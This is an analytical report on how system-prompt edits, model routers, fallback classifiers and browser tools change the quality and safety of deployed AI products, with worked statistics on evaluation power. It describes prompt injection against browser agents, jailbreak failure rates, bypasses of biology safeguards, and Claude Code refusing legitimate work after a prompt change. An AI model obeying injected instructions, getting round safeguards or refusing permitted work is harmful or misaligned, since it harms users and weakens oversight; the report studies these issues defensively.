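Opus 4.7 writes at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but more expensive. One of Anthropic's several remedies was a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing in which the chosen evaluations showed no regression. The line also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although it was meant to fix a problem with Opus 4.7.

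While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations of the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation or publish a figure for Sonnet 4.6. A drop in one of many evaluations can occur by chance, since twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold produce one false alarm on average. The similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

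InfoQ also repeats a Reddit user's claim that the instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the numerical limits, so they may come from other lines that Anthropic never promised to remove. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts.

### Overlapping changes

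The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March, and some subscribers still had medium effort when the word limit arrived. One user might therefore have had a model that reasoned less and also lost its earlier reasoning, while a colleague on another plan noticed nothing. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, which it could not at first distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Companies also have some reason to discount such complaints. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied making significant changes.

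Outside evidence correctly suggested that Claude Code had got worse, but did not identify the causes. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before an edit to editing straight away. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide the full reasoning from users without reducing it. The shift she found began in late February, before any of the three changes, so the postmortem may not explain all of it. In early February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason.

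Interactions between prompt lines also complicate ablation. Anthropic says the word limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the limit while keeping the other changes can reveal such an effect, but adding it to an older prompt might not. If two lines cause the same harm, removing only one may change nothing because the other remains. Removing each pair in turn would catch this, but a prompt of twenty lines has 190 pairs.

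### How many tasks a test needs

Anthropic did not disclose the size of its evaluations or say whether "3%" means percentage points, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the old prompt passes 70% of coding tasks and the new one passes 67%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when nothing has changed. The corresponding standard normal values are 0.84 and 1.96, respectively.

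If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the pass rate and d the drop. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.03, this gives about 3,660 tasks for each version. (Using the separate rates of 70% and 67% raises the figure to about 3,760.) If "3%" meant three per cent of the pass rate, or 2.1 points, the requirement would rise to about 7,500.

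Giving both versions the same tasks is more efficient, because easy tasks that both pass and hard tasks that both fail no longer add noise. What matters is q, the share of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d².

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, with the new prompt breaking 6.5% and fixing 3.5%, the tester needs about 860 shared tasks to detect the net loss of three points. Models answer partly at random, so even two runs of an unchanged version will disagree on some tasks. At 20% disagreement, the tester needs about 1,740 shared tasks.

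A smaller evaluation could easily have shown no regression. If each version is tested on a different set of 500 tasks, the chance of detecting the three-point drop is only about 18%. If both versions are tested on the same 500 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the chance is about 57%. A finding of no regression means little unless the developer also reports how small a drop the test could have detected.

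Safety tests can need even larger samples because the failures are rarer. Detecting a doubling of Fable 5.1's failure rate on claude.ai, from about 0.5% to 1%, would take about 4,700 requests per version, with the same power and separate samples. But a developer does not always need statistical certainty before acting. Removing a line that only saves words does little harm, and Anthropic removed this one as soon as it saw the drop.

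### What Anthropic promised and what it has done since

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue line-by-line ablations, and to restrict changes written for one model to that model. It also promised that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a broader set of evaluations, a soak period and a gradual rollout.

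In a gradual rollout, a developer gives a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is a fixed wait before the next step, to give slow faults time to appear. Even a one-day soak period would have included many sessions that had been idle for an hour. If the developer chooses the first users at random, it can also compare them with everyone else over the same days. That comparison would have helped to separate the overlapping faults of March and April. The developer still has to measure the right thing, because ordinary sessions have no known correct answers to check against.

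The best evidence of what followed is *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the transcript of a July interview with Anthropic employees Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They said that a designated owner must approve any change to the system prompt and that each model now has its own prompt. Wu described a set of external evaluations, a larger internal set, and new tests for model behaviors that annoy users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job. She answered "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit was an improvement.

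By then the team had cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%, a far larger edit than the word limit. Shihipar said this "took a bunch of evals". The interview broadly supports the promises about separate prompts and evaluations, but Anthropic has not published a log showing whether it ran those evaluations on every prompt change.

By October the team had a staged release process. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes putting changes behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release) and releasing them first to employees, then gradually to the public. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the same post, adds that changes to caching and system prompts count as medium risk and need one person's approval, while the riskiest code needs two. Before a change joins the main code, the automated checks run again on the combined result.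 They can catch two changes that break the program only when combined, but not a small loss of quality that they don't measure.

Wang reports that the share of changes the team had to reverse fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of changes more than doubled. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. The reversal rate also reflects only faults that somebody noticed. During a sprint in August, staff on another product, claude.ai, likewise kept risky changes behind flags and released the riskiest to employees first. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), the team says none of the more than 3,000 changes caused a customer-facing incident.

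Releasing to employees first partly conflicts with the April promise. Employees who try features early are not using the exact public version, and that difference was one reason internal use had missed the faults, so Anthropic needs some staff on each version. Neither Wang nor the July interview gives the share of staff on each, or the length of any soak period.

In a later prompt change, Anthropic kept some of these promises more visibly than others. Around 27 October, users found two new sentences in Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 that told the model not to recreate a specific existing game. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* reports that Anthropic delivered the sentences from its servers rather than through a normal software update, and confirmed them on 30 October. Anthropic limited the change to one model, as it had promised in April, but users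 found it before the company explained it. None of the accounts shows whether Anthropic evaluated the sentences beforehand or released them gradually.

Developers soon complained that Claude Code was refusing legitimate work. The most detailed complaint came from a business that makes digital versions of board games for clients. It is unclear whether this work was legitimate, because the developer first called it licensed and then acknowledged that the games' publishers had not authorised it. Other users reported refusals to reverse-engineer software (work out how a finished program operates). One told Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*) that the refusals stopped when he switched to Opus 4.8. That does not identify the cause, because Opus 5.5 may also have had different cybersecurity safeguards. Running the refused requests on Opus 5.5 with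 and without the two sentences, and with everything else fixed, would show whether the sentences caused the refusals.

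## The GPT-5 router and the redirection of sensitive requests

The Claude Code faults changed how a model worked on a task, whereas a routing change affects which model gets the task. OpenAI made a router central to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

### A learned switch

The router chose between gpt-5-main, the fast model, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, based on the conversation and the user's stated wishes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the mini versions, for users who had reached their message limit, would only come into use the week after launch. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that it is unclear what counts as the model because OpenAI presents the router and all these models together as GPT-5.

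OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. None of these measures safety directly. For example, if users often switched away from the slow model because they disliked waiting, further training could send it fewer requests, including some that it handled more safely. A log that tracked only the weights of the answering models would not record this change.

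### Safety results for each model

OpenAI published GPT-5's safety results model by model. In one test it inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had an automated grader check the answers. The failure rates, worked out from the published scores, were:

| Type of request | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity and non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
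| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The fast model failed roughly 7 to 50 times as often as the reasoning model, so the outcome of a jailbreak attempt depends heavily on where the router sends it. OpenAI tested parts of the assembled product. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and other testers worked inside ChatGPT itself. But the system card doesn't report a failure rate for the full system with routing, or how often the router sent a dangerous request to the model more likely to answer it.

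The route also determined which safeguards applied. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and ran a two-stage biology monitor on all traffic to that model and its mini version. It described no such monitoring for gpt-5-main, the faster model. Routing a biology question to gpt-5-main therefore moved it outside the monitor. That may be acceptable if gpt-5-main is not capable enough in biology to be dangerous, but a test of the monitor alone would not show that these questions had bypassed it.

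### Traffic shares and failure rates

Let wᵢ be the share of requests that model i receives and rᵢ its failure rate on those requests. The failure rate of the whole system is

R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

Suppose the fast model fails on 1% of its requests and the reasoning model on 0.2%. If the reasoning model receives 20% of the traffic, the system's failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.84%. If the reasoning model's share rises to 80%, the rate falls by more than half, to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.36%, even though neither model has changed.

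This calculation assumes that each model's failure rate stays the same when its share changes. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas a router deliberately gives them different ones. A more accurate formula separates the kinds of request:

R = Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ wᵢₖrᵢₖ,

where pₖ is the share of all requests that are of kind k, wᵢₖ is the fraction of that kind sent to model i, and rᵢₖ is that model's failure rate on it.

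For example, suppose 200 of every 10,000 requests are sensitive. Both models fail on 0.1% of ordinary requests, but on sensitive ones the fast model fails 10% of the time and the reasoning model 2%. The table compares three routers that each send 2,000 of the 10,000 requests to the reasoning model.

| What the reasoning model receives | Fast model's expected failures | Reasoning model's expected failures | Total failure rate |
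|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each kind | 23.8 in 8,000 | 2.8 in 2,000 | 0.27% |
| All sensitive requests and 1,800 ordinary ones | 8 in 8,000 | 5.8 in 2,000 | 0.14% |
| Ordinary requests only | 27.8 in 8,000 | 2 in 2,000 | 0.30% |

A benchmark with the same overall mix of requests would predict a failure rate of 0.27% for all three routers, because it measures each model's average rate and the routers all send the same share of traffic to each model. Production logs can also be misleading. When the reasoning model receives all the sensitive requests, its failure rate is 0.29%, compared with 0.10% for the fast model, even though it fails no more often than the fast model on any kind of request. A company that compared only these two rates might send fewer sensitive requests to the reasoning model and make the product more dangerous.

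When a developer changes the router, the overall failure rate changes only because of requests that now go to a different model. If requests move from the fast model to the reasoning model, the overall rate falls by the share of all requests that moved times the difference between the two models' failure rates on those requests. The developer can run a stored sample of requests through the old and new routers, pick out those whose route differs, and grade both models' answers to them. The sample needs extra sensitive requests, since a random one would contain few. Rerunning a benchmark on each model separately would not detect the router's effect, because each model's scores would be the same before and after the change.

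### Routing faults and undisclosed switching

The router failed on the day of the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025, and in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). OpenAI was also adjusting the router's decision boundary, which determines whether a request goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. Users who noticed an improvement could not tell whether it came from the repair or the new boundary.

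Altman described the fault as a loss of quality. His description suggests that the router's failure sent difficult requests to the fast model. If so, ChatGPT was probably also easier to jailbreak that day, but OpenAI published no measurement of this. Altman promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Users were then in what Goldman (2025) described as a revolt against the router itself, in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

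On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave safety as the reason, arguing that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

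Users noticed the switching later that month. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation posted on X on 27 September found that ChatGPT was passing prompts to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". This is a user's analysis, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching itself. In a statement quoted by Willison, Turley said that OpenAI had started to test a safety router, which could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive conversations. He said that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

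Many of the objections came from people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, and got answers from a different one. Users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask about it. The Decoder also pointed out that the scope had grown from "acute distress" to any sensitive or emotional topic. OpenAI had announced its general intention without giving a start date or naming a version, so the change comes close to Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update.

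OpenAI's reason for preferring reasoning models is consistent with its jailbreak results, but those results don't test the redirection. The GPT-5 system card has no results for a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Separate tests of each model also wouldn't cover a conversation that switches between them, where each model continues from the other's answers. A suitable test would have measured how many distressed users the router missed, how many ordinary conversations it redirected, and whether the redirected users received better answers.

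### An updated model with published tests

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the updated model with the 15 August version. The share of responses without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental-health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a new test of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Scores improved in twelve of thirteen categories, but the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a separate test of factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

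OpenAI built the two new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August scores greatly overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Still, readers could see what had improved, by how much and with what trade-offs. The addendum has no such comparison for the safety router, which OpenAI had begun testing only days before the update and which served many of the same users.

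The update also left far less for the router to improve, because the default model's failure rate on the mental-health test fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. If the model that received the redirected messages failed that test more than 7.4% of the time, redirection would now make answers worse. The addendum gives no score for that model. An update to one model can therefore call for a new test of the router, even if the router stays the same.

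### The retreat from automatic routing

In November OpenAI moved part of the routing decision into a model. According to the system card text that Willison quotes, GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before answering, while a separate option, GPT-5.1 Auto, still routed requests between models. If a model learns in training when to think, changing that behavior means changing its weights, which companies already treat as a reason for new tests.

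On 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. They now received GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose another model. OpenAI recorded the change in dated release notes, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes, although The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* calls the removal quiet. The notes refer to switching "for reasoning", a phrase that does not by itself show whether OpenAI still redirected sensitive conversations.

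*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of press reporting, states that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months but had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

Using August's failure rates for jailbreaks about non-violent crime, a rough calculation gives an overall failure rate of 6.2% if 7% of such prompts go to the reasoning model and 6.6% if none do. The rollback would therefore have had little effect on safety if the router had been sending the same proportion of dangerous requests as of ordinary ones to that model. If it had been sending most dangerous requests there, removing it could have increased the failure rate several-fold. The true effect also depends on GPT-5.2 Instant, which the summary describes as safer than its predecessor.

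By then the August results were nearly obsolete. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT on 13 February.

### A weaker model as a safeguard

In 2025 OpenAI routed messages from distressed users to a model that it expected to respond more carefully. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also routed suspicious requests to less capable models.

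OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, says that requests that look like risky cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2, and that the company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI introduced this rerouting with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company planned to notify users of its Codex programming tools when it rerouted them, but did not yet do so. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. On the API, instead of rerouting a request, OpenAI could return an error and temporarily withdraw access to the model. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI later showed a message about additional safety checks and let the user choose whether to retry with a faster, less capable model.

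Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a similar fallback. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

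Fable 5 at first gave less effective help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry that Willison describes, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. A hidden loss of quality is worse for users than a visible switch, because they may trust a deliberately weakened answer. It can also distort outside research, since a tester may record the weakened answer as the best the model can do.

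Even a visible fallback complicates outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included those answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the Opus answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Scores with the fallback measure the product customers use, but they don't show what Fable 5 could do if someone got past the classifiers. The index included many science questions, so the 8% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of ordinary sessions.

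This kind of safeguard only works if the fallback model is worse at the dangerous task, and a smaller or older model may not be. In OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks in August 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the full gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated online retailer. Neither model met OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk, but the result shows why a developer should test a fallback model on the skill it wants to withhold. The developer should repeat the test whenever it switches to a newer fallback, which may have the skill its predecessor lacked.

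### Missed misuse and wrongly diverted users

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer sets a threshold t above which the request goes to the fallback. Let m be the share of requests that are misuse, a(t) the share of misuse that the classifier catches (its recall), and b(t) the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake (its false positive rate). As shares of all requests,

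missed misuse = m(1 − a(t)), and wrongly diverted requests = (1 − m)b(t).

Raising the classifier's threshold means that fewer legitimate users lose the better model, but more misuse gets through. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are misuse. With a low threshold, the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, so it misses 5 dangerous requests and diverts about 30,000 legitimate ones. With a higher threshold, it catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.45%, so it misses 15 dangerous requests, three times as many, and diverts about 4,500 legitimate ones, a fall of 85%. Even then, about 98% of the requests it diverts are legitimate, because misuse is so rare.

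OpenAI published rates of missed detections and false alarms for the biology monitor it used with GPT-5. The first stage, which picks out conversations about biology, had a recall of 96.0%. The second, which judges whether the content is dangerous, had a recall of 83.8% on deliberately difficult cases, and 64.7% of the items it flagged were dangerous. For every 100 dangerous items in that test, the second stage missed about 16 and wrongly flagged about 46 items that were not dangerous. OpenAI had measured these rates for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because the monitor used the same models. The rates therefore don't show whether the monitor performed equally well on text written by GPT-5.

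Anthropic has made its safeguards stricter at some times and looser at others. It suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 under a US government directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier trained to block a bypass that Amazon had reported. The bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes Anthropic's admission that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

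Anthropic then loosened its safeguards. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For Fable 5.1 in September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

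These percentages alone don't show whether the safeguards became more accurate. A better classifier can wrongly divert fewer requests without missing more misuse, whereas raising the threshold generally means missing more. To distinguish the two, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same set of dangerous requests and compare recall, the share each version catches. Permitting vulnerability research turns some previously correct blocks into errors, so recall on the old test set would fall even if the classifier followed the new policy perfectly. That change calls for a judgement on whether the newly permitted work is safe, including how easily someone could turn a discovered vulnerability into an attack.

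False positives also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The strictest threshold isn't automatically the safest, because any risk from customers' requests remains if they move to a product with weaker safeguards.

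Users can also change the route. Anthropic lets them turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same option for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. At OpenAI, the additional checks for GPT-5.6 can depend on an account's recent activity as well as the request itself. A tester with a new account may therefore get a different response than a customer who has triggered several warnings. Testing that safeguard requires sending the same requests from accounts with different histories.

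## New tools: browsers, connected accounts and live internet access

Unlike a router, a new tool can leave the same model answering every request, but it changes what the model's answers can lead to.

When an assistant without tools gives a user the wrong date for a flight, the user may notice the mistake before paying. If the assistant can fill in the payment form, the same mistake leads it to buy the wrong ticket. The model may make errors no more often than before, but each error does more harm and the user has less chance to catch it.

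Browsers and mailboxes also let strangers write part of the model's input, the x in f(W, C, x). In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page or email that the model may read. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the user's other messages to the attacker. A test that covers only attacks by the user will miss prompt injection.

A tool also lets the model take steps it could previously only describe. A chat model can explain how to search a hundred obscure papers for one measurement, but with a browser it can run the search for a user who lacks the skill or patience.

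These effects need different tests. The developer can check whether the model asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible, plant hostile instructions in pages the model will read, and measure how far the model gets with a dangerous task when it has the tool.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products: Operator, which used a remote browser, and deep research, which wrote long reports from web sources. It also added a terminal for running code and connectors to accounts such as Google Drive. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk.

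ChatGPT agent had new weights as well as new tools. OpenAI describes it as a new model in the same family as o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and gave it separate safety training. A difference from o3 could therefore come from the tools, the training or both.

A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. It applied the classification as a precaution because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several gains that each look minor could together cross it. Configuration changes can add up in the same way, so a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can approve every change without noticing their combined effect.

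SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals. It found the agent roughly equal to o3 on tasks that gain little from combining many sources, and better on tasks that gain a lot. On ten questions that required thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. SecureBio also had two virologists question the agent for about ten hours, and concluded that its skill with sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" useful to a malicious user. These results suggest that the tools, or the training to use them, mattered more than any general improvement in biology.

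The system also changed while SecureBio was testing it. Instead of working through long chains of searches and code, the agent began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on parts of two benchmarks then fell below o3's. OpenAI's card mentions an "apparent change" in the agent's functionality but gives no cause. If SecureBio had run only those two benchmarks, it might have concluded that the new product was less capable than the old model. Assessors therefore need a log of configuration changes made during the assessment as well as after it.

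OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped novices. People with science backgrounds outside biology answered long questions about producing abrin or anthrax, one quiz with search engines and another with the agent:

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found no sign of one, but smaller effects remain possible. If the two abrin groups are treated as independent, the gain could be anywhere from about −3 to +15 points. The novices used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards in place, so the results are better evidence of what that product would give a novice than of what the agent could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

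### Injection tests and restrictions on the agent

OpenAI compared the agent with the version of Operator that ran on o3. The table gives the share of test cases that each handled safely:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 95% | 89% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Does not fetch private data and leak it | 67% | 75% |
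| Asks for confirmation before relevant actions | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% |

The newer model did worse on four of the five, and it failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch private data. These cases were deliberately difficult, and the injection tests covered the model without the monitors and filters around it. The agent almost always asked for confirmation before actions that OpenAI considered critical, such as completing a payment.

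Some of OpenAI's checks were very small. In one, testers tried eight tasks with a high risk of revealing sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. A system that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in seventeen.

OpenAI compensated for the model's weaknesses by limiting what it could do. In sensitive settings, such as a logged-in bank account, the agent paused when the user looked away from the conversation. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets. The company also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, so that an attacker could not extract those facts.

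OpenAI wrote that it might revisit all three restrictions. Anyone who later relaxes one should rerun the injection tests first. Switching on memory, for example, would put more private data within reach of a model that failed a third of the data-theft tests, even though the change looks like a convenience and involves no new model or tool.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards on o3 with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks, which get around the safeguards for a wide range of requests. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them. Regression tests for a new product should therefore include attacks that succeeded against the previous one.

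### One model with and without tools

A tester has to keep the model's weights fixed to isolate the effect of a tool. OpenAI ran several tests with and without browsing, all of them measuring capability or bias. Browsing helped somewhat on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. It made no visible difference when the agent tried to reproduce published AI research, even though code from the papers was online.

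Browsing also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may find an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI treats this as contamination, and in some evaluations it reports results only for models without browsing. This makes sense for measuring how well a model reasons. But a person looking for dangerous information benefits whether the model finds the answer or works it out, so a test of the product should leave browsing on. The exception is when a model finds the published answers to the test itself, because its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on other questions.

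None of these comparisons measures whether the same model refuses fewer harmful requests once it has tools. The nearest evidence in the card involves different models. ChatGPT agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories of OpenAI's harder test of disallowed content, which consists of conversations. But it carried out 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks it should have refused, compared with 2% for Operator with o3. Because both the requests and the models differ, the tools may not explain the gap. Still, a developer that looked only at the conversation results would have expected ChatGPT agent to be safer on the financial tasks too.

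A controlled test would give one model the same harmful requests under different tool settings. Let hᵢ(T) be the chance that the model gives harmful help with request i when it has the tools T. The effect of the tools is then the average, over all requests, of

hᵢ(T) − hᵢ(no tools).

Testers need to run the model in at least one more setting, in which the tools are present but return nothing useful. If refusals fall there too, the cause is probably the agent's instructions or its way of working. If they fall only when searches succeed, the retrieved material is the more likely cause. The grader also has to check what the model did, because a model can refuse in its final message after it has already sent the requested email. Testers can use simulated websites and mailboxes to check this without harming anyone.

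### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension is a clearer example of adding a tool to an existing model than ChatGPT agent is, because it runs on general-purpose Claude models that people also use without it. The extension lets a model read pages, click and fill in forms using the user's logins. Anthropic introduced it as a pilot in August 2025, under the name Claude for Chrome.

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks* reports that new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero on a set of browser-specific attacks, such as malicious code hidden in form fields. Users also had to confirm high-risk actions, and the extension could not visit some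 kinds of site, including financial services.

In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the fixed cases with an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. Anthropic tested each of four models alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. This design shows how much of an improvement comes from the weights and how much from the configuration, which ChatGPT agent's results could not show.

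Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, reports a newer test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers:

| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Claude for Chrome's model | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| 2026 test | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 test | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

In the 2026 test, Opus 4.5 had the strongest safeguards available to Anthropic in November 2025, which were probes that scan web content for likely attacks and warn the model. The probes made almost no difference against the newer attacks. Opus 5 had improved probes and a separate classifier that checks each action before it runs. With the same safeguards as Opus 5, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low severity.

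Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks a test uses. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 on Anthropic's older test, even without the probes and classifiers, compared with 3.8% on the newer one. The older test ran in Cowork, a related product, which may account for part of the gap. An Anthropic help page gives customers a rate below 0.08% for the configuration with Opus 4.8, on a test that combines known techniques and appears to be the older one. Safeguards can also become less effective as attackers learn, even if the weights and configuration stay the same, which is a reason to repeat injection tests on a schedule as well as after changes.

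Anthropic's 2026 percentages count only attacks that reached the model. Sometimes the model never opened the hostile page because of choices it had made. This happened more often with Opus 4.5, so its rate per planted attack was lower than 17.6%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, which matters most for interpreting the 0% results. Zero successes in 300 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

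Small rates also matter more as a product gains users. Suppose people give the extension a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 exposes it to a hostile instruction. Of those 100 daily attacks, about 11 would succeed at the pilot's 11.2% success rate, while at 0.3% one would succeed about every three days. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds than with a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, about 230 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

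The general release also changed permissions. Claude had needed the user's approval for every action, but it can now carry out those that the classifier judges safe and consistent with the user's request, unless the user chooses to go back to approving actions. Because an automated check replaces the user's review, the classifier's misses matter more. A classifier that checks actions may also miss an injection that only makes the model's final answer false, a result that OpenAI lists among the dangers for its own agent.

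### AISI's runs with live internet access

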